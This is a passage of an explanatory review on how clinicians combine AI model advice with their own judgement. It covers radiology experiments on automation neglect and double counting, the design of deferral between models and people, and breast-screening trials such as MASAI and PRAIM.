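In the new experiment, the model was again more accurate than most of the humans, outperforming 78% of them. It scored 0.85 on area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the model's output and a radiologist's reading would score 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy.

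Seeing the AI model's probabilities closed 18.3% of the average gap between the radiologists' answers and the model's, so they were not ignoring it. But their answers came no closer, on average, to the reference standard. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. This is a small improvement on an average error of about 22 percentage points, but it shows that the radiologists could use extra information when it came in a familiar form.

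The model's average effect was near zero because it helped in some cases and did harm in others. Radiologists improved when the model gave a finding a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. The model also helped when radiologists were unsure before seeing its output, and did harm when they were already confident that a finding was absent.

Giving the model's flag half weight cannot cause this harm by itself. The resident who does so moves from 25% to 50% when he should reach 75%, so he moves too little but in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who weighs her own reading correctly and only underweights the model never makes a worse decision for having seen its output, because whenever she changes her mind, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. The radiologists must therefore have been making another mistake.

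To find it, the researchers fitted a version of the odds formula with adjustable weights:

log posterior odds = d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading + b × log likelihood ratio of the model's advice

Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives full weight to both the advice (b = 1) and her own assessment (d = 1), and uses the likelihood ratio that the advice has for a person who already knows what she knows. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d and automation bias when b is larger. In the version that best fit the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, which is automation neglect. That version also used the AI model's likelihood ratio as if the radiologist had not already seen the X-ray, so she counted the shared evidence twice. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect, and a special case of it is better known as correlation neglect.

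Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain finding, and a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 60%. The model gives 30% based on the same X-ray. That is low for an X-ray this suspicious, so she should lower her estimate. But if she treats the model's score as separate evidence, she compares it with the usual 10% and raises her estimate. The real radiologists showed this pattern, raising their probabilities on average when the model gave between 20% and 60%.

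Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how double counting should affect the radiologist's judgment. In about 25% of readings, it would still move her judgment in the right direction and not too far, and there the model reduced error by 9.5 percentage points. In about 52%, it would move her judgment in the right direction but too far, and error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 22.5% or so, it would move her judgment in the wrong direction, and error rose by 4.2 points. Weighted by their shares, these effects nearly cancel out, which is consistent with the model's near-zero average effect on error.

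The finding that uncertain predictions do harm comes directly from the randomised comparison. The double-counting explanation is less certain because it depends on more assumptions, including that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture what she saw in the image, and because the researchers had not registered that analysis in advance. They also tested a plausible alternative, that radiologists raise their estimates but refuse to lower them, perhaps for fear of being sued. That explanation fails because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the model was confident that a finding was absent.

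Misunderstanding the tool is not a likely explanation either. All participants saw fifty worked examples and had to answer questions about the tool correctly before starting, and only 16% thought the model was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. The experiment's weakest point is its reference standard, the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. That average may be wrong, although the results held under several other ways of building the standard. The experiment also does not show whether months of practice with feedback would correct the weights.

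The case counts in the chest X-ray data that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, discussed in the previous section, match two of the groups here. The two papers therefore almost certainly describe the same radiologists and are not independent evidence. The time saving in those data also looks doubtful, because Agarwal and colleagues found that the model slowed radiologists by about 4%. The faster assisted readings may come from the 35 people who saw the model's output only when viewing an image for the second time.

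### When shared evidence makes advice harmful

If double counting is the problem, a model's usefulness depends on what it knows that the clinician does not. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, make this precise. They split the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of the model's information beyond what the clinician knows − loss from combining it badly

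The value of advice to an ideal reasoner cannot be negative, because they could always ignore it. Advice does harm when the loss from using it imperfectly is larger than that value.

Both parts depend on overlap, the share of the model's information that is redundant for this clinician. In the clot example, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 but rests on the same gap in the dye that the resident saw, so it only raises his ratio from 3 to 9, a factor of 3. A weaker model with a ratio of 4, based on blood tests he has not seen, would raise it from 3 to 12 and put the chance of a clot at 57%. The weaker model would add more, and he could correctly multiply its ratio by his own. A hospital that chose on accuracy alone would buy the model that helps him less.

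Amin and colleagues then examine what happens as models improve but clinicians keep double counting. With little overlap, advice helps from the start. With moderate overlap, a weak model makes the clinician's decisions worse, and only a stronger one makes the pair better than either alone. With heavy overlap, pairing the clinician with the model is never the best choice, and she should work alone until the model is good enough to replace her on that task. In all three cases, the model alone eventually performs best.

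That last conclusion depends on two assumptions, that clinicians never learn to use advice better and that overlap stays roughly constant as models improve. The second is plausible for a program that reads the same image as the radiologist, but less so for one that gains access to new records. The framework does fit the X-ray experiment, where CheXpert had no information that the radiologists lacked. It gives hospitals a reason to consider assigning some cases entirely to either the clinician or the model.

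### When advice stops a clinician from looking further

In the cases so far, the clinician has finished gathering evidence before the advice arrives. In practice she can still open old records, order a test or examine the patient again, all of which take effort. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision-maker who combines evidence perfectly but chooses how much more to gather after seeing the advice. They judge the advice by the quality of the final decision and don't count the effort it saves.

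In one example, 100 patients fall into three groups. Thirty have a mild illness, and treating one of them scores 1 point. Sixty have a condition that makes the treatment dangerous, and treating one of them scores −3. Ten are severely ill, and treating one of them scores 3. Withholding treatment scores 0 for everyone.

If investigating takes as much effort as Chen and colleagues assume, the doctor finds it worthwhile when she has no advice. She treats about 13 of the mildly ill, 9 of the severely ill and 1 of those whom treatment harms, for a total of about 36 points. If a model identifies every severely ill patient without error, she treats all 10 and scores 30. Treatment would harm two in three of the other 90, and she can gain at most 1 point per patient, so investigating them is no longer worth the effort. She treats none of them, including the mildly ill, who would have benefited. The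 total falls from 36 to 30 even though the advice was perfect and she used it rationally. The doctor herself is better off because she has saved the effort of investigating.

Chen and colleagues also prove that when the patient has only two possible states, such as clot or no clot, advice may lead the doctor to search less but never lowers the average quality of her decisions. Harm requires at least three possible states. Most patients who are short of breath have that many, since the cause may be a clot, pneumonia, heart failure or something else. If a model settles one of these questions, the doctor may stop investigating the others.

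The argument is mathematical and does not measure how often clinicians stop too early. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* offers some related evidence, again from radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical history. It reports that without AI output, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable, and that with AI output, this relationship reversed. The radiologists already had the history in front of them, so using it less could have saved them only attention. Agarwal and colleagues found no interaction between AI output and history on average, but an average could hide a change in which cases benefit from the history.

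### Physicians who follow wrong advice

In other experiments, clinicians gave a model too much weight. This concern predates today's models. Agarwal and colleagues trace their use of "automation bias" to a 2009 paper on why people sometimes make worse decisions with computer support. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* covers a later imaging experiment, after which one of the researchers warned about relying too much on whatever the computer says.

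*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would abandon an AI's advice once their own patients' outcomes contradicted it. The study consisted of two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

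In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label, "highly sensitive", and 56% of the others. At those rates, about five fewer patients in every 30 would recover with the unfavourable label than with the favourable one. The physicians afterwards rated the drug from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50. They rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

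In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the favourably labelled patients and 37% of the others, and they rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was 0 for both. In the group with the unfavourable label, the average physician left 19 of the 30 patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, so a lack of untreated patients to compare with does not explain these results.

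Only part of this is due to the AI. People often credit a useless drug when most patients recover anyway, and neither experiment included a group of patients without labels. The effect of the labels is the difference between the two groups, about 20 points in each experiment. Vinas and colleagues also did not compare an AI's labels with a human expert's. They had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study, so physicians may simply trust any official-looking classification. The physicians' opinions of AI made no measurable difference to how they treated patients.

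Following the labels was also sensible at first, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the AI might be unreliable. Their mistake was to keep following it after seeing dozens of outcomes. In practice, physicians usually have more information, including medical knowledge that may help them recognize a bad suggestion.

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave registered doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the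 recommendations for three of the six cases.

Because the physicians could ignore the recommendations, the trial is closer to ordinary use than an experiment that forces them to follow advice. However, it compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Suppose a physician would solve a case 60% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with a correct recommendation. If she rejected every planted error and reasoned as well as she does alone, she would still score 20 percentage points lower on those cases than an equally skilled colleague who got correct recommendations. Any gap between the two groups therefore mixes automation bias with the loss of useful help. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group without the model, or a count of how often physicians gave the planted answer.

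### How one clinician can make both mistakes

In a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, described radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence". The estimates from the X-ray experiment imply that the same radiologist can trust AI too little in some cases and too much in others during one shift, without changing how she thinks. The phrase therefore need not mean that some radiologists are sceptics and others are believers.

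A radiologist with the average weights, 0.88 for her own reading and 0.26 for the model, might be looking for a finding that one patient in ten has. Without the model, she would put the first patient's probability at 30%. The model gives 1%, based on features she hadn't noticed, and the correct combined answer is 4%. She goes down only to 20%, which is automation neglect. For the next patient, she would say 10% on her own. The model gives 50% because of a shadow she has already examined and recognised as harmless, so she should stay at 10%. She goes up to 20%, which is automation bias in that decision, even though she generally gives the model little weight.

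Telling her to trust the model more would correct one mistake but worsen the other. If she gave both opinions full weight, she would reach the correct 4% for the first patient but estimate 50% for the next. She needs to know why the model's estimate differs from hers, which she can't learn from a percentage alone. Prompts, explanations and a different reading order might help her find out.

A clinician's confidence also matters, because one with a weak opinion has less evidence to count twice. That fits the gains among radiologists who were unsure. But doubt is not a reliable sign that the model is right. The physicians treating an invented disease had no knowledge of their own to rely on, and they followed worthless labels.

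The direction of the advice affects what a radiologist does as well as what she believes. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical participant regarded a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. This implies that she would recommend treatment or follow-up when she put the probability of a finding above about 33%. Advice that raises her estimate from 25% to 40% therefore changes her recommendation, while advice that lowers it from 65% to 50% does not, because both estimates are above the threshold. The radiologists recommended no action in 69% of their decisions, so advice that raised their estimates could change more decisions than advice that lowered them.

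Individual results also vary around these averages. In the X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the model. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would improve, but later research cited by Agarwal and colleagues found larger gains among those who were good at judging their own accuracy.

A hospital will miss most of this if it records only how often clinicians override the model. If a model raises ten correct flags and ten false ones, a radiologist who rejects only the correct flags has the same override rate as one who rejects only the false ones. To tell them apart, the hospital needs each radiologist's opinion before seeing the advice, the advice, the final decision and what the patient turned out to have.

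## Which cases should go to the model, to the clinician or to both?

The radiologists in the X-ray experiment did worse when the model gave an intermediate probability. A hospital could therefore let the model decide the cases where its confidence is high and give the rest to a clinician. Unlike triage, this approach, called deferral, leaves some cases without a human reader.

### From a score to a decision

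With chest X-rays, the model scores each image by the probability that a certain finding is present. Two thresholds divide the scores into low, middle and high bands. Under a simple rule, the model reports low-scoring X-rays as normal and high-scoring ones as abnormal, and a radiologist reads those in the middle. The middle X-rays go to both the model and the radiologist if she sees the model's score, or to her alone if the hospital hides it.

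The right thresholds depend on the cost of each kind of error and the cost of a reading. Suppose that a missed finding costs 100 units and an unnecessary follow-up costs 10. A radiologist's reading costs 2 units: 1 for her time and 1 for the mistakes she makes on average. If the model's probability p is well calibrated, the expected costs are:

- the model reports the X-ray as normal: 100 × p
- the model reports it as abnormal: 10 × (1 − p)
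- a radiologist reads it: 2

Expected loss is lowest if the model reports "normal" when p, the probability that a case is abnormal, is below 2%, reports "abnormal" when p is above 80%, and leaves the rest to the radiologist. The lower threshold is so close to zero because a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. If the radiologist's time becomes scarcer and the loss assigned to it rises from 1 unit to 2, the thresholds move to 3% and 70%, and the model decides more cases.

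This calculation assumes that the radiologist makes equally harmful mistakes on every X-ray. In practice, she will probably read some X-rays better than others, and a hospital has to measure which ones she reads better.

### A thousand X-rays

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays. It calls 600 of them clear because the model's score is close to 0% or 100%, and it calls the other 400 unclear. In the clear cases, the model errs in 1% and the clinician alone in 3%. In the unclear cases, the model errs in 15% and the clinician in 8%.

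| Who decides | Errors in 600 clear cases | Errors in 400 unclear cases | Total errors | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6 | 60 | 66 | 0 |
| Clinician alone | 18 | 32 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Model for clear cases, clinician for unclear cases | 6 | 32 | 38 | 400 |

Splitting the cases between the model and the clinician leads to fewer errors than using either alone, and takes 600 fewer readings than using the clinician alone. Nobody has to combine two opinions about the same X-ray, the step that went wrong in the radiologists' experiment.

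The advantage depends on the model's error rate in the clear cases. At 3%, the model would make 18 errors there, as many as the clinician, and the split would result in 50 errors in total. Above 3%, the split is less accurate than the clinician alone, although it still saves the clinician 600 readings. The hospital would then have to decide how many extra errors to accept for that saving.

The clinician's error rate may also change once she reads only the unclear cases. If she makes 44 errors on them, an error rate of 11% instead of 8%, the split does no better than the clinician alone.

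Counting errors can also mislead when some are more harmful than others. If the model reports all 600 clear X-rays as normal, each of its six errors is a missed finding. The clinician's 18 errors on the same X-rays might be 3 misses and 15 false alarms. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the model's errors total 60 and the clinician's total 45, so the hospital would do better to have the clinician read these X-rays too, unless it values the saved time more than the difference.

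### Designing for how people respond

A hospital cannot rely on a clinician's past error rate, because people may work differently once a model sorts their cases or shows them its opinion. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper revised in August 2026, proposes a method that accounts for this. The researchers tested it on fact-checking by members of the public, not clinicians.

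The method needs two measurements. The first is how often the model gives each probability, after the designer has calibrated the probabilities. The second is V(x), the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see the model give a probability of x. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%, and 70% of the time when it gives 30%, because its answer is then "no". The model should decide alone wherever V(x) is lower than the model's own accuracy, and a person who sees the model's probability should decide wherever V(x) is higher.

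V(x) already includes the effects of overconfidence, distrust and reduced effort, so the designer can choose an arrangement without knowing how much each contributes. In the experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. They saw a probability from GPT-4o for each statement and could search the internet. When the model gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, which improved on the model. When it gave 81%, they were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always agreed with it. People outperformed the model only when its probability was between 33% and 69%. The method therefore recommended leaving statements in that range to people and the rest to the model.

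It also recommended showing people the model's exact probability. For example, showing 40% and 60% is better than showing 50% for both if people's average accuracy at 40% and 60% is higher than their accuracy at 50%. As far as the researchers could tell, this held across the whole range of probabilities in the fact-checking data. It may not hold for radiologists, who did worse when shown intermediate probabilities, so a hospital might find that it should hide some of those probabilities.

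In the second stage, new participants worked under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share of statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the model's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probabilities | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of only three probabilities | 72.5% |
| Model decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probabilities | 74.7% |
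| Model decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probabilities | 74.9% |

The model alone scored 73.3%, so dividing the cases between the model and people beat both the model alone and people who saw its advice on every case. Almost all the benefit came from choosing who decided each case. Showing people the model's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

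All five results were within 1.6 points of what the first stage had predicted. Older methods for sorting cases assume that people will do as well on the cases they receive as they did on similar cases without the model. In the three-level arrangement, such a method would have predicted scores of 61% on the statements with low probabilities and 74% on those with high probabilities. People scored 73% and 78%, and the new method had predicted 73% and 79%.

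The fact that a case has reached a clinician is also informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a finding, and the model clears 600, of which 2 show it. The finding is then present in 98 of the remaining 400, or about 25% instead of 10%. A radiologist who still expects 10% will start with too low an estimate. The hospital needs to tell her the new figure, and the method accounts for how she responds to it.

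Hospitals have reason to be careful with the method because it assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the evidence behind it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky say that this assumption typically fails when the person and the model rely on overlapping evidence. The overlap was small in the fact-checking experiment, but a radiologist and an X-ray model look at the same image. The participants also made a different mistake from the radiologists. They gave their own information too much weight, whereas the radiologists gave the model too little. A hospital would have to measure V(x) with its own staff and then test the recommended arrangement, as the researchers did. The method also lets a hospital weight misses more heavily than false alarms.

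Researchers can use the method to predict what happens when the model improves, without running a new experiment on people. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, would get 86.4% of statements right on its own with web search. The best split between the model and people would get 86.7% right and would still send 13.9% of statements to people. If people decided every case with the model's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

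### Charging for the radiologist's time

A hospital may not think people's time is well spent if they decide 13.9% of cases but improve the result by less than half a point. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) factor that time into the decision in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*. They reanalysed the readings of 324 chest X-rays by the group of 159 radiologists from the experiment in the previous section. For each X-ray and finding, their program uses the image, the model's probability and the type of finding to choose between the model alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the model.

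A reading scores 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the right answer, so a reader who gives 80% to a finding that is present scores 0.8. The researchers subtract a penalty whenever a radiologist takes part. With a penalty of 0.02, a radiologist is worth involving only if she brings the probability at least 2 percentage points closer to the right answer on average.

| Charge per reading | Cloudy areas in the lungs: share read by a radiologist | Score after charge | Heart and centre of the chest: share read by a radiologist | Score after charge |
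|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 0.795 | 78.5% | 0.768 |
| 0.02 | 53.8% | 0.763 | 1.5% | 0.767 |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 0.716 | 0% | 0.768 |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0.697 | 0% | 0.768 |

The radiologists raised the score for cloudy areas in the lungs from 0.697, which the model reached alone, to 0.795. For the heart and the centre of the chest, the score was 0.768 whether they read most of the X-rays or none. A hospital that set one rule for the whole image would either waste radiologists' time on the heart and the centre of the chest or lose accuracy on the cloudy areas.

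With penalties of up to 0.05 for using a radiologist, the program scored 0.010 to 0.028 higher than the single arrangement that had looked best in training. But for cloudy areas, it stopped using radiologists at too low a penalty. At a penalty of 0.05, keeping them on 93.8% of cases would have scored 0.748 (0.795 − 0.047), well above the program's 0.716. Such errors are unsurprising in a test of only 65 X-rays. The penalties are also invented, so a hospital would first have to decide how much accuracy it would give up to save a minute of a radiologist's time.

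### When the model withholds its advice

Researchers have usually tested deferral on past cases. In 2023, for example, a team led by Google researchers published CoDoC, a system that learned from old readings when to rely on a model and when to defer to a clinician. These tests take a clinician's earlier, unaided answer and assume that she would give the same one if the system sent her the case.

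*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. A model scored each condition separately.

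Every clinician first treated three patients without the model and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. These were all of the model's wrong scores and a few correct ones (about 11% of those withheld). Clinicians in this second group had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

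The results below cover only the conditions for which the model's score was one of those marked as harmful.

| | No model | Harmful score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatment back to its level without the model. But clinicians still omitted 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without the model. Diagnoses followed the same pattern, with clinicians missing more illnesses. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which could be due to chance, but the rise in omitted treatments was statistically significant.

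Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the warning. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. A hospital could avoid the second problem by withholding all the model's scores for a patient, but that would also withhold the correct ones.

Experience with decision support tools may help. The share of needed treatments left out was 13 percentage points higher with the model than without it among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians with experience were also older and more likely to be physicians. All the clinicians treated their unaided cases first, and they worked from written descriptions rather than with real patients.

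The experiment gave deferral an unusual advantage, because the researchers knew the right answers and could withhold every wrong score. In practice, a model can only estimate which of its scores are wrong, so it will still show a wrong score when its confidence estimate is high, and that score will do the same harm as before. In the 1,000 X-ray example, the clinician's error rate on unclear cases could rise by only three percentage points before the split lost its advantage in accuracy, so a change in her behaviour as large as the one in the experiment could matter a great deal.

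### Two large tests in breast screening

Breast screening offers the strongest evidence from patients, because the studies are large and doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers that screening missed. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. Women in the comparison group had standard double reading without the model.

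The German PRAIM study left more of the existing routine in place. It compared double reading with and without AI support at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The model labelled mammograms as normal or highly suspicious only when its confidence was high, and gave no prediction on the rest. If a radiologist was about to pass a highly suspicious mammogram as normal, a "safety net" prompted them to look again.

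| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,915 | 463,094, of whom 260,739 had AI-supported screening |
| How women came to have AI-supported screening | At random | Radiologists chose whether to use the model |
| Who read with AI support | One radiologist for scores of 1 to 9, two for a score of 10 | Two radiologists |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
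| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 22 and 20, among the first 80,033 women | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Still to follow when the study appeared |

In both studies, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The model could influence the decision to call a woman back for further tests, but people made that decision. Neither study therefore tested full deferral, in which nobody reads the cases that the model clears.

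Sending a mammogram to one reader instead of two still saves a lot of work. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in MASAI went to a single reader. For every 100 women, that makes 110 readings (90 single readings, plus 20 for the other 10 women) instead of 200. This 45% reduction is close to the 44.2% reduction in workload that the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives for the trial.

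The number of cancers found at screening is an incomplete measure of success, because some would never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers are a better test of what screening missed. In the MASAI trial, these were cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The final results appeared in the *Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI support than with standard reading.

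The rate with AI support was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval only narrowly met the trial's target, and the trial did not establish that the model reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes, and the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women with AI support and 93 among 52,872 without. Fewer interval cancers were large (38 against 48) or invasive (75 against 89) with AI support, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive results, not statistical tests.

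Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from cancers found at screening. At the rates in the table, the AI-supported group had about 75 more of these but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so these women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish between the two.

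MASAI also changed two things at once. The model determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them. The marks may have produced the extra detections while the triage reduced the workload. If so, a hospital that adopted only the triage would save time but might find fewer cancers. A trial would need a group with triage but no marks to separate the effects.

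PRAIM comes closer to everyday use. It included equipment from five manufacturers and 119 radiologists, regardless of their experience, and the developer could update the model during the study. But the radiologists chose when to use the model, so they might have used it for women whose mammograms were different. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers recorded. The higher detection rate, 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI support against 5.7 without, is weaker evidence of cause and effect than MASAI's result, even though PRAIM included more women. Of the women recalled, 17.9% had cancer with AI support and 14.9% without, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more women.

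According to EMJ's *AI-Enhanced Mammography Screening Shows Promising Results in Nationwide Study*, a later analysis of the PRAIM data suggested that screening with AI could cut workload by 56.7%, with 15% fewer recalls and 16.7% more cancers found. Removing the second reader from every mammogram would save only half of the readings. If workload means readings, a larger saving would require leaving some mammograms without a human reader, which nobody in PRAIM did.

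In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, the model acted as an independent third reader of each mammogram, alongside two radiologists who didn't see its result. If the model's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The researchers could then compare combinations of readers for the same women. One radiologist and the model found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the model alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

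The last figure is the closest these trials come to measuring a model working alone, but people still discussed the mammograms the model selected before recalling anyone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies were designed to answer different questions. A screening programme should look for the trial that divided the work most like the way it plans to.

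### Should clinicians and models have separate roles?

In the journal *Radiology* in 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for dividing work more clearly between radiologists and AI models. If radiologists are bad at combining their own judgement with a model's, hospitals can design the work so that radiologists rarely have to. Rajpurkar and Topol described three arrangements. The model can prepare the case, for instance by gathering the patient's history, before the radiologist interprets the image. The radiologist can interpret the image first and leave the model to draft the report. Or the hospital can assign some cases to the model, some to the radiologist and some to both.

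The fact-checking experiment supports the third arrangement, since dividing the cases worked nearly as well as collaboration. The breast screening trials support a more limited version, in which the model takes over some readings and a person still makes the final decision. Where the law allows a model to report alone, three objections remain.

A model's average error rate can hide its failures on a rare disease. Suppose that six of the 600 clear X-rays show a disease that hardly appeared in the model's training data, and the model reports all six as normal. If it gets the others right, its error rate is still 1%, the figure that justified the split, even though it missed every case of that disease. A radiologist may not recognise the disease either, but she may notice that something looks odd and ask a colleague. The hospital can send certain groups of patients to her regardless of the model's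 score, but only groups that it knows to be at risk.

A model's accuracy can also drift as patients, scanners or software change, and clinicians won't see the extra errors if they don't read the clear cases. Suppose the model's error rate in those cases rises from 1% to 3%, the point at which the split stops being more accurate than the clinician alone. If clinicians reread 30 of the 600 cases, there is a 40% chance that the sample contains no errors. Rereading 300 would turn up about nine errors, compared with three at the original rate. That would make the increase easier to notice, but would use half of the readings that the split was supposed to save. In PRAIM, the developer continuously monitored the model's predictions, which takes less work than rereading. Monitoring can show that the model is labelling more mammograms as normal, but not whether the labels are right.

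Even an improved model can change how a rule divides cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of the same software on past mammograms. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would therefore reduce the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads from 12.9% to 6.5%. It could also change how many healthy women get the top score, and therefore the radiologists' workload. A hospital has to recheck its thresholds after every update.

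By the same figures, a programme that let the model clear every mammogram with a score below 10 would miss about one in eight of these cancers with the older version and one in fifteen with the newer. A much lower threshold could reduce the misses, but the model would then clear fewer women and save less work. Keeping a single human reader, as in MASAI, preserves the chance to catch such cancers and still cuts the workload by 44%. This works well for a programme that now uses two readers, but a clinic with no radiologist would not lose a human reading by relying on the model.

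## Do the order and form of the advice matter?

When a clinician still reads the case, a hospital can choose how to display the model's advice and whether to show it before she forms an opinion (a model-first workflow) or after she has recorded one (a clinician-first workflow).

### What changes with the order

A resident who sees a model's flag before he opens the scan may start from the model's answer and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being given a suggested category. The very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The experiment did not test a different order, so it does not show how many of these errors the radiologists would have avoided by rating the mammograms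 before seeing the suggestion.

If the resident records his opinion before he sees the model's advice, the model's errors cannot influence what he records. He can still count the same evidence twice when he combines the two opinions, but the hospital will know where he and the model disagreed.

In the example of the 100 clot scans, the resident read first and disagreed with the model on 13 scans, and the senior radiologist reviewed all 13. Suppose the resident instead sees the model's flags first and accepts 9 of the 12 he would otherwise have rejected, of which three are right and six are wrong. The senior radiologist then reviews 4 scans instead of 13. The hospital still finds 19 clots, but it also reports six that do not exist, and its records show that the resident and the model agreed on 96 of the 100 scans.

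Recording an opinion can also make a clinician stick to it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people had to make a provisional decision before they saw a model's recommendation. Deciding first could make them less likely to accept the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, and they found such systems less useful. A clinician-first workflow may therefore reduce automation bias but increase automation neglect. If the model is right in most disagreements, the workflow may lead clinicians to reject more good advice than bad.

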